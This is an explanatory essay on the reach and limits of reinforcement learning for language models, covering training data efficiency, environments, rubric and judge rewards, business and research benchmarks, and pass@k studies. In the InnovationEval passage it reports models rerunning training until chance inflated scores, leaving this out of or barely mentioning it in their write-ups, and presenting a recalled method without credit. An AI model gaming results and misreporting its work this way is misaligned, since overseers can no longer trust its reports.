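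R1-Zero's results support this reply. Its 5.3 million attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits of information, about as much as 1.8 million tokens of text, or fourteen books, at 3 bits per token. Yet its success rate in a mathematics contest rose fivefold, which nobody would expect from training on fourteen ordinary books.

Millidge also points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a target for every token. This is weaker evidence, since imitation may do worse only because it ignores failed attempts. Imitation can also be efficient when the examples are relevant, as in TRACE, where imitation alone helped an agent more than reinforcement learning alone. Progress depends on how much of the information concerns the task, which varies within both kinds of training.

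Ord accepts much of this, noting that a hastily written web comment may teach a model little of value, while success or failure is nearly always relevant. Millidge accepts that so few bits can make only a limited change to a model. Reinforcement learning can sharpen a skill that the model nearly has, but it couldn't teach the model a language from scratch. On both arguments, then, the starting success rate matters a great deal.

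In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Q, a programming language that financial firms use and that appears in little public code. The 7-billion-weight model had already trained on text about Q, but it solved none of the test problems at the start. The reward gave partial credit for each test a program passed and a bonus for passing them all. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 89.1% of the model's programs were valid Q, but only 5.0% solved the problem.

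The researchers then began training with two worked examples in front of half the prompts, and gradually reduced that share to zero. The examples helped the model succeed early enough for training to reinforce its successes. It eventually solved 26.3% of the problems with no examples in the prompt. Partial credit had helped the first model learn to write valid code, but getting many complete solutions required a higher early success rate. But with a different training algorithm, adding examples this way made a small model worse at two of five puzzles.

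Low information per attempt should also increase the computation needed for further gains. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's benchmark results to compare more training with more computation at the time of answering. Matching the gain from 100 times as much answering computation typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, the same pattern would require four times as much training to match a doubling of answering computation. Low information per attempt doesn't fully explain this pattern. If reinforcement learning were less efficient by a constant factor, it would need more computation at every level, but each further gain would still take the same proportional increase. To explain the pattern, its efficiency would have to fall as training continued.

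### Where new tasks come from

Developers also need a steady supply of tasks, including harder ones as the model improves. A program can generate some kinds without limit. To make a factoring problem, it can multiply two primes, such as 59 and 509, and keep them as the answer. Agashe and colleagues used Reasoning Gym, a collection of such generators, which produces puzzles such as combining four numbers to make 24. Longer numbers or lists make the problems harder. In games, a model can play against copies of itself, so its opponent is always near its own level and it wins about half the time. Each win or loss then provides close to one bit of information, the maximum for a result with two outcomes.

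Generated puzzles cover only a small part of what people want models to do. To train a model on office work, developers have to build an environment with software, files, a task and a grader, and restore it to the same state before each attempt. Patel writes that AI companies spend billions of dollars on environments, but that copying applications such as Gmail and Slack still takes a lot of human labour. Prime Intellect runs a public hub where developers can share environments. The company's Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann discuss it in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*.

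Models may take over much of this work. Patel expects them to become able to build accurate copies of complex applications, and notes that building the copies would itself be a good programming exercise to train on. Similarly, AlphaProof has already practised on easier versions of each mathematics problem written by a language model. This is relatively safe in formal mathematics because the same proof checker can grade solutions to every new problem. In a copied application, a model could write both the task and the test for success, and the same misunderstanding could affect both.

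Patel also discusses a more speculative possibility he calls dreaming, in which a model would watch a real workplace, build a simulation of it and practise there. The program EfficientZero did this with simple video games. After two hours of real play it could probably beat a human beginner with the same experience, because it worked through dozens of simulated games for each step of the real one. A business is much harder to simulate than a video game. If the simulated customers accept a price that real ones would refuse, more practice will strengthen the model's tendency to charge that price.

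If environments remain expensive, progress may depend on how far skills carry over from the tasks developers can build to other tasks. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge describes a future in which AI is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but much less useful elsewhere. Millidge thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already somewhat improves performance on other tasks. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, says in the same discussion that models still get held up where their judgement is weak or they can't check their own work well enough.

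## Does the method reach open-ended tasks such as running a company?

Finetuning has not yet made a language model superhuman at running a company, consistent with Cotton-Barratt's 2023 guess. Models can keep a simulated vending machine running, and an AI agent runs a real café, but in a recent simulation of a vending business, most models did worse than a simple stock-management rule. Developers have had more success turning judgement into a score, which lets them train models on work that no program can check exactly. They also hope that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks, but researchers disagree about how much this happens.

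### Why profit is hard to train on

Profit looks like an excellent metric because it is a single number, accountants compute it by agreed rules, and more of it is better. But it is hard to get enough attempts at running a company to learn from. GRPO compares several attempts at one task from the same starting point, and developers can't do that with a coffee shop. Eight identical shops in the same town would take one another's customers. If the shops opened one after another, each would enter a market that the earlier ones had changed.

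A company's results also have many causes. Suppose a model running a coffee shop raises prices in June, the office building next door closes in August, and the shop ends the year with a loss. Policy-gradient training would then make every decision the model made that year less probable, including the good ones. Only a comparison across many shops could show that the higher prices didn't cause the loss.

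Testing a change in business strategy can require thousands of companies. Suppose a change raised the share of new companies that succeed from 10% to 12%, which would be valuable to investors. By the sample-size formula for audience tests, detecting that improvement would take about 3,800 companies with the change and 3,800 without it. At $100,000 per company, the test would cost more than $750 million, and the results would take years to arrive.

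Monthly accounts provide earlier feedback, but they can be misleading. Young companies often lose money because they are spending on things that will bring in money later, so a model trained on its first quarter's profit would learn not to invest. Imitating founders doesn't solve this problem either, because most of their small decisions leave no record and the people who write about their companies are disproportionately the ones who succeeded.

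Human founders also get few attempts, but they cope partly by learning as they go, and a company that lasts ten years gives them plenty to learn from. Language models seem poor at learning this way. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a long, strategically rich board game. The models play reasonably well from the start but have shown little or no improvement from one game to the next.

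### Vending machines, online shops and a café

A simulated business removes most of these obstacles, because software can run a year of trading in hours and restart from the same day. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each model ordered products from suppliers by email, and a second agent did physical jobs such as filling the machine.

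Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it treated its orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived, and told the second agent to stock the missing products. When this failed, it searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent emails warning of "critical business failure" and announced that it was closing the business. It later sent an emergency email about fees charged after the closure.

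The mistake that ended this run was about a delivery date, not about prices or customers. A person would probably have waited a day and checked again. In a long task, a small error like this can spoil every later decision, so a model needs to be reliable as well as good at business. Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet still have trouble with harder versions of the task.

*AutoVend* (2026) gives the model a network of vending machines that share a warehouse. Products earn nothing until someone puts them on a machine's shelves, and each restocking visit costs money, so the model has to decide which machines to visit, when, and what to bring. Four of the five models tested did worse than a fixed rule for controlling stock. Such a rule might refill a machine whenever its stock falls below a set level.

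Such a rule is a low bar, since it can't negotiate or change its plan. But managing stock is a well-studied problem with good standard solutions, so the rule may be better than an untrained person. One model beat it, which suggests that the task isn't beyond language models in general. These tests used existing models, so they don't show how well a model would do after finetuning on the simulator's profits.

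Other simulations from 2026 include more of the difficulties of running a business. *AutoVend* describes MerchantBench, in which an online seller gets some feedback quickly and some late, and E-Commerce Bench, in which several online stores share stock and receive payments after a delay. Developers could train models in environments like these because they provide a score and can be reset, though real customers may behave differently from simulated ones.

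The most realistic experiment is Andon Café, which Epoch AI describes as a real café owned and operated by an AI agent. Epoch AI expects more tests like it, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of conventional benchmarks. The café's accounts would be hard to interpret without a similar human-run café nearby for comparison, and even a single comparison would be weak evidence. Such experiments are therefore more useful for finding out what goes wrong than for measuring whether an AI or a human manages better.

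### Scoring answers against a checklist

If the real outcome is too slow or noisy, developers can score the work itself. A good business plan names its customers and estimates its costs, and a reader can check for both long before the company makes any money. A list of such criteria is called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rubrics could supply the reward for reinforcement learning in medicine and science.

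They used OpenAI models to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, based on a reference answer. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, then judged whether each response met each item. The reward was

reward = (sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of all the weights)

Essential rubric items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall had a weight of 0.9. An ordinary verifiable reward is a rubric with only one item, such as "the final answer is 59".

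A hypothetical rubric for a patient's question about a sudden, severe headache has four items. The essential item is to tell the patient to get emergency care, the important one is to ask when the pain began, the optional one is to use plain language, and the pitfall is recommending a drug that could make bleeding worse. The weights add up to 2.9. A response that meets everything except the question about timing scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. One that leaves out only the advice to get emergency care scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, so its reward is only slightly lower even though the omission could be fatal.

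Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed rubric weights could be brittle in practice. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10 worked better. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, using GRPO with 16 attempts per question. The relative improvement over training on a judge's score without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations scored with rubrics written by doctors, and 7% on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA.

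In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare rubrics written by people with rubrics written by a model.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
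| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitation came last, which is consistent with the argument for training on a metric. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics. A model that learns to cover every likely item on a checklist will do well on HealthBench even if a doctor wouldn't prefer its answers. The gain on GPQA, which doesn't have this problem, was much smaller.

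Much of the benefit came from the reference answers. When models wrote rubrics without them, the rubrics were hardly better than a direct comparison with a reference answer. So the method still depends on someone who already knows what a good answer looks like. A model may still surpass the expert, since its answer can meet more of the criteria than the expert's did. But an answer earns no credit for a good idea that the rubric's writer didn't think of, and a new company often depends on such an idea.

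Generic rubrics did worse than ones written for each question, because criteria such as "the response is concise" miss what a particular question requires. Developers therefore need many specific rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work in which combining rewards from rubrics and exact checks did better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning in mathematics, which a program that checks only the final answer would miss.

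### Training the judge

How well a rubric works depends on the model that applies it, so some developers also train that model. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a language model to act as the reward model. It writes out its reasoning before giving a judgment, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs a number directly.

The judge first learns by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, getting credit for correct verdicts. It then compares several attempts by the model in training, and its verdicts become that model's reward. The researchers trained the judge on responses from the same model it would later grade, so that it learned to recognize that model's typical mistakes. This worked better than training it on other models' responses or prompting a larger model to act as the judge.

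Aggarwal and colleagues report that their method beat both ordinary reward models and rule-based checkers on mathematics and physics problems, some of them hard to verify. It also did better on following instructions, where there is no correct answer to check against. A learned judge can beat a rule-based checker in mathematics because an equation or a matrix can be written in many equivalent ways, and a simple program may not recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. The researchers collected 168 cases in which a widely used checking program disagreed with OpenAI's o3 about whether an answer was right. o3's verdict matched the existing human label in 94% of them.

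A judge trained on questions with known answers can grade an essay only if its skill at judging carries over, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before scoring were better to train against than judges that don't. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with such a judge outscored several leading models on the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark. A model that small is unlikely to write better than the leading ones, so its score probably comes partly from qualities that model judges tend to score highly.

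Model judges can also be inconsistent about the qualities that matter most in open-ended work, such as novelty. In the Allen Institute for AI's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, small changes to the set-up produced very different verdicts. If developers used such verdicts as a reward, much of what the model being trained learned would depend on how they had worded the judge's instructions.

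### Splitting a company into checkable parts

Another approach is to divide a long task into parts that each have a metric. A company can score much of its work this way, using tests for software, click rates for advertisements, and later sales for demand forecasts. A model could become superhuman at several of these jobs without being trained on profit.

The parts don't necessarily add up to good work, however. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't easily use as it was, because it lacked enough tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. Agents released since early 2025, when these were current, are much better programmers, but the problem is general. The tests measured only what the code did, while the projects' maintainers also cared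 about whether they could maintain it.

Running a company also requires deciding which parts of the work are worth doing. A company can have excellent code, effective advertisements and accurate forecasts for a product that few people want. Profit would be the natural metric for these decisions, but they also give a model the fewest attempts to learn from.

### Judgement in AI research

AI research offers better evidence about open-ended tasks than business does. It includes work that a program can score, such as making code run faster, and work that depends on judgement, such as choosing what to study. Companies and outside evaluators have also tested models much more thoroughly on AI research than on business.

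METR charts the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time they take a person. On the original chart, this length doubled about every four months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

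Two of the new tasks illustrate the weakness. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. That is a demanding standard, since METR's staff design such tests for a living and need something they don't already have. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use models as judges, because judges have to score arguments.

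*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model was better than experts at one kind of research judgement. The test has eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Each run ends after 40 hours of processor time on an Nvidia H100 or 120 hours in total. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

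Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that the experts needed 2.3 times as much computation to reach the same score. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then. Measured by final score instead of computation saved, however, progress has continued at the old rate, doubling every 14.6 months.

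These results are compatible with METR's. In TasteVal, the researchers had already chosen the problem and every experiment returned a number, so a model could see whether its last idea had worked. METR's evaluation designers had to work out what was worth measuring and got no score along the way. Models may therefore be good at judging how to reach a goal but poor at choosing one.

### Rediscovering a published method

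A clear metric isn't always enough, even in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which models have to carry out a whole research project. The models had to invent a language-model training method that would beat a strong existing one. The human baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper came out too recently for the tested models to have seen it.

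OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the part of it that followed the rules achieved only 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying earlier methods the model had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

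Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted them. A person would therefore have to check all the work, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

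Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in their training data, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest after partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The models therefore had difficulty implementing a known idea, as well as finding a new one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because SDPO is a published success. Many human projects fail and never appear in print, so matching SDPO is harder than matching a typical researcher's work. The test also covers just one discovery, but it resembles running a company in ways that TasteVal doesn't. The model had to find its own idea from a very large space of possibilities, each experiment was expensive and gave noisy results, and the budget allowed few serious attempts.

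### Do checkable skills carry over?

If training on proofs and code improves a model's general ability, developers may not need a metric for running a company. Anthropic believes that measured skills rise together, and benchmark statistics support this. Epoch AI notes that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even in different fields, and that a single number summarizes most of a model's results.

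That pattern has two possible explanations. Models may have some general ability that improves all their skills, as intelligence does in people. Or companies may work on every field at once, for example by buying training data for each, in which case the scores would rise together even if training in one field didn't help in another. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect good performance on a task that nobody trains on. Benchmarks also mostly cover tasks that are easy to score, so a correlation among them is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to score.

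There is direct evidence that skills transfer to similar tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues trained four models on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects. The models also improved by 7.5–17.5% on a contest with numerical answers and by 12–25% on multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably never trained them on, and that they write large programs nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones. All of these tasks have checkable answers, so the results show that a skill can transfer to a new format or setting, but not that it transfers to work without a clear standard.

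Toby Ord, who doubts that reinforcement learning is a source of broad ability, expects models to make less progress on tasks that can't be checked. On that view, models would keep improving at managing companies, but much more slowly than at mathematics.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their own project, CRUX, leading agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They still expect AI to improve quickly and plan to repeat the test with better models. The rejections show a gap, but one round of reviews can't show that it is growing.

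Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found some evidence that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify.

Workplace data suggest that AI models handle much shorter tasks than extrapolations from benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times the one OpenAI observed and 41 times the one Google observed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. But the extrapolations convert scores on Epoch AI's general index into task lengths, so part of the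 difference may come from the conversion.

Open-ended work could be improving at the same rate as benchmarks despite a 33-fold gap. If task lengths double every four months in both benchmarks and real work, real work is about 20 months behind, since 33 is roughly five doublings. The gap in hours would keep growing while the delay stayed the same. If real work doubles more slowly, as Naam's comparison suggests, the delay gets longer. Ord's position and that of Kapoor and colleagues require this slower doubling, and four months of data from one company are too little to establish it.

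Open-ended tests can also hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that people judge an idea or experiment by whether it is good enough to use. Successive models could get steadily closer to that standard while all their ideas were still rejected. During that time, METR's staff would find no useful designs, and CRUX's reviewers would accept no papers. Then, within a model generation or two, many ideas might pass at once. A graded score such as InnovationEval's can detect improvement earlier. Owen and Bye write that recent models do far better on it than models would have a year before.

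## What limits does the model itself set?

Cotton-Barratt warned that the model space may cap performance on some tasks even when the metric and the data are good. A model can fall short because it has too little computation to solve the task, because it starts too weak to produce successes that training can reward, or because its gains from training level off. Finetuning can't add computation to a forward pass, but it can teach a model to use more passes. Researchers dispute whether finetuning can add abilities that the base model lacked, partly because they mean different things by an ability.

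### What one forward pass can compute

In long division, each step needs the remainder from the step before. To divide 30,031 by 59, a person first finds that 59 goes into 300 five times, leaving 5. Bringing down the next digit gives 53, which is too small, so the next digit of the answer is 0. Bringing down the last digit gives 531, which is exactly 9 × 59, so the answer is 509. A thousand-digit number takes about a thousand such steps, one after another. A language model has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 60, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If each layer did one step, 60 layers would complete only 60 of the thousand steps.

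Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer's forward pass can compute only what a certain kind of shallow circuit can. The circuit consists of simple gates, each of which turns on when enough of its inputs are on. It can grow wider as the input gets longer, but the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence stays the same. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which is true of real models. The limit holds for every setting of the weights, so training cannot remove it.

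Some problems appear to need more depth. Suppose someone rearranges five cups over and over, and a model has to say where each cup ends up. Most complexity theorists believe that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can do this once the sequence of rearrangements is long enough, although nobody has proved it. Perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board is harder. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time it takes grows exponentially with n, so one forward pass can't manage it for every n. Because these results concern inputs of unlimited size, they don't rule out a network large enough to play perfectly on an ordinary board.

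Long division is a less clear example than it looks. *Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication* (Hesse, Allender and Barrington, 2002) showed that shallow circuits can divide numbers of any length, using a very different method from the one taught in schools. So the theory doesn't rule out a transformer that divides in a single pass. But training may never produce such a method, and the school method has to be done one step at a time.

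A chain of thought removes most of the limit, because the model can write down a remainder and use it in the next pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how many steps the model can write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly modified transformer can keep track of the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as a fixed power of the length. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but finetuning may not find them.

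DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write longer solutions when its reward depended only on the answer. But errors accumulate over a long solution. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will get a thousand-step division right about 0.004% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. A chain of thought therefore helps most when the model is already very reliable at the individual steps.

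### Counting success over many attempts

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and under the standard objective an answer with zero probability stays at zero. To find out what a base model can already do, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. In practice, they usually generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and estimate pass@k for each problem as

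1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If one of four attempts is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion weights on six sets of mathematics problems. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

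The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After training, it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

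The researchers also followed one 7-billion-weight model through training:

| Training steps | Training problems, first attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, first attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

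In the first 150 steps, first-attempt success on new problems rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than 1. In the next 300 steps, first-attempt success rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Most of the drop in pass@256 therefore came while the model was still improving on its training problems but learning little that carried over to new ones.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding reasoning they could already produce, but didn't give them new reasoning. They contrast this with distillation, which did teach a model something new. A model of the same size, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

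A base model can overtake a trained one on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, even if it succeeds far less often on each attempt. Suppose a base model solves every problem 1% of the time. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or 92%. Suppose a trained model always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@k is 90% for every k, so the base model is ahead from 230 attempts onwards. The extra solved problems are an advantage if an exact checker can pick out the correct answers, but without one a user would have to find one or two correct answers among hundreds of wrong ones.

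### Lucky guesses and longer training

Some of the base models' successes after many attempts may be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was correct too. They compared the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with a version trained with the DAPO method, and had a smaller reasoning model check each solution several times.

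The base model caught up with the trained model when only the answers had to be right, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the developers had collected the base model's training data. The gap was smaller on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

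Yue and colleagues had also checked for guessing by reading some solutions themselves. Of the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, they could judge six, and five of those had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The same was true of 24 of the 25 hardest questions in a set of school word problems. So the base model's rare successes were not all luck. But Yue and colleagues checked few problems. Wen and colleagues checked many more, but relied mostly on a small model to judge the solutions. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' recovery on AIME, but these studies don't establish how much.

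Guessing can't explain much in programming, because a program rarely passes a set of tests by accident. Results in programming conflict. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover as in mathematics, whereas Wen and colleagues found that a trained 7-billion-weight model kept its lead on most versions of the benchmark LiveCodeBench. They used different models and training recipes, which seems to matter a great deal. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared two copies of a Qwen model, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. At large k, their pass@k on a set of programming-contest problems moved in opposite directions.

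The same researchers found the clearest gains where the base model rarely succeeded. On a puzzle called BoxNet, training on mathematics raised a Qwen model's first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and its success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Training a Gemma model on the same problems also raised its success on BoxNet within 1,024 attempts, but lowered its first-attempt success.

Longer training is another possible answer to Yue and colleagues. *ProRL* (2025) reports new solution strategies in a model with 1.5 billion weights after prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the training took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 processor-hours. ProRL also used a mixture of reasoning tasks and several techniques to keep training stable, so the longer training may not explain the new strategies. Wen and colleagues report that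 ProRL's developers acknowledged some loss in pass@k. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, which used only mathematics, pass@256 kept falling as training continued.

### Building new abilities from old ones

Practice on simple steps can enable a model to solve a long task it has never practised. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four artificial symbol systems, designed so that models could not have memorised the answers. One imitates the rotors of an Enigma cipher machine. Each state is three letters. To combine two states, the model adds the alphabet positions of the corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. Combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. The other systems use coded moves along a line, knitting instructions and turns of a Rubik's cube.

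Researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained version solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on those was about 60%.

Multiplication explains most of this. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it gets five steps in a row right 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the whole chain succeeds 17% of the time. In the experiment, the product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on whole chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This is encouraging for long proofs made of familiar steps, but it is weaker evidence about proofs that need a kind of step the model never tries.

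Problems that a model never solves are difficult to train on directly, because the model learns nothing through GRPO from a group of attempts that all fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to help models solve such problems. They first gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem. They then chose ten problems that it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it hadn't solved at all, and trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to these. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times for each of five models.

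Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models' average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models still left 350 problems unsolved, so they must have failed at 38 that their base models had solved.

This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself because of the teacher's solutions, since Yue and colleagues agree that a model can gain abilities from a teacher. Some of the starting scores also look too low. A model that DeepSeek had already trained for reasoning solved only 15.2% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, on its first attempt. Many of its answers may have been cut off or badly formatted. If so, part of the improvement would have little to do with mathematics.

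Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model to break hard problems into simpler questions. Without using an outside teacher, they then trained another copy with those questions as hints. The hints raised pass@k, which suggests that the models had the knowledge they needed but often failed to combine it. Specific hints helped more with the first attempt, and general ones helped more over many attempts.

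### A few decisions in each solution

Reinforcement learning changes little of what a model writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-weight Qwen base model with a version trained by GRPO on mathematics. They then had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training.

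| How the solutions were written | Correct on first attempt, 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and that one word gave the base model about a third of the benefit. The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often, usually before checking something. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's success to 4.5%, so the word helps only in the right places. In 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

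The "few decisions" were few only relative to the solution's length. The trained model supplied about 250 of 6,200 tokens, or 4%, and each one affected everything the base model wrote next. Solutions written this way were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The experiment shows that the base model could write most of a solution once the trained model made the important choices. Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

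### What counts as a new ability?

Part of this dispute is about definitions. If any chance of success above zero counts as having an ability, reinforcement learning can almost never create one, since base models give nearly every text some probability. Yue and colleagues use a more practical standard and count a problem as solvable if the model solves it within the number of attempts they tested, at most 1,024 in their main comparisons. Wang and colleagues require success at least one time in eight, and treat a problem as beyond the model if the model fails it 128 times in a row.

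The five-step chain with a 0.24% chance of success falls between these standards. The base model will probably fail it 128 times in a row, so Wang and colleagues would usually say that the model can't do it. But it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, which Yue and colleagues would count as being able to do it. Both groups could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether training had added an ability. Whether a right answer with faulty reasoning counts as a success also depends on the definition used.

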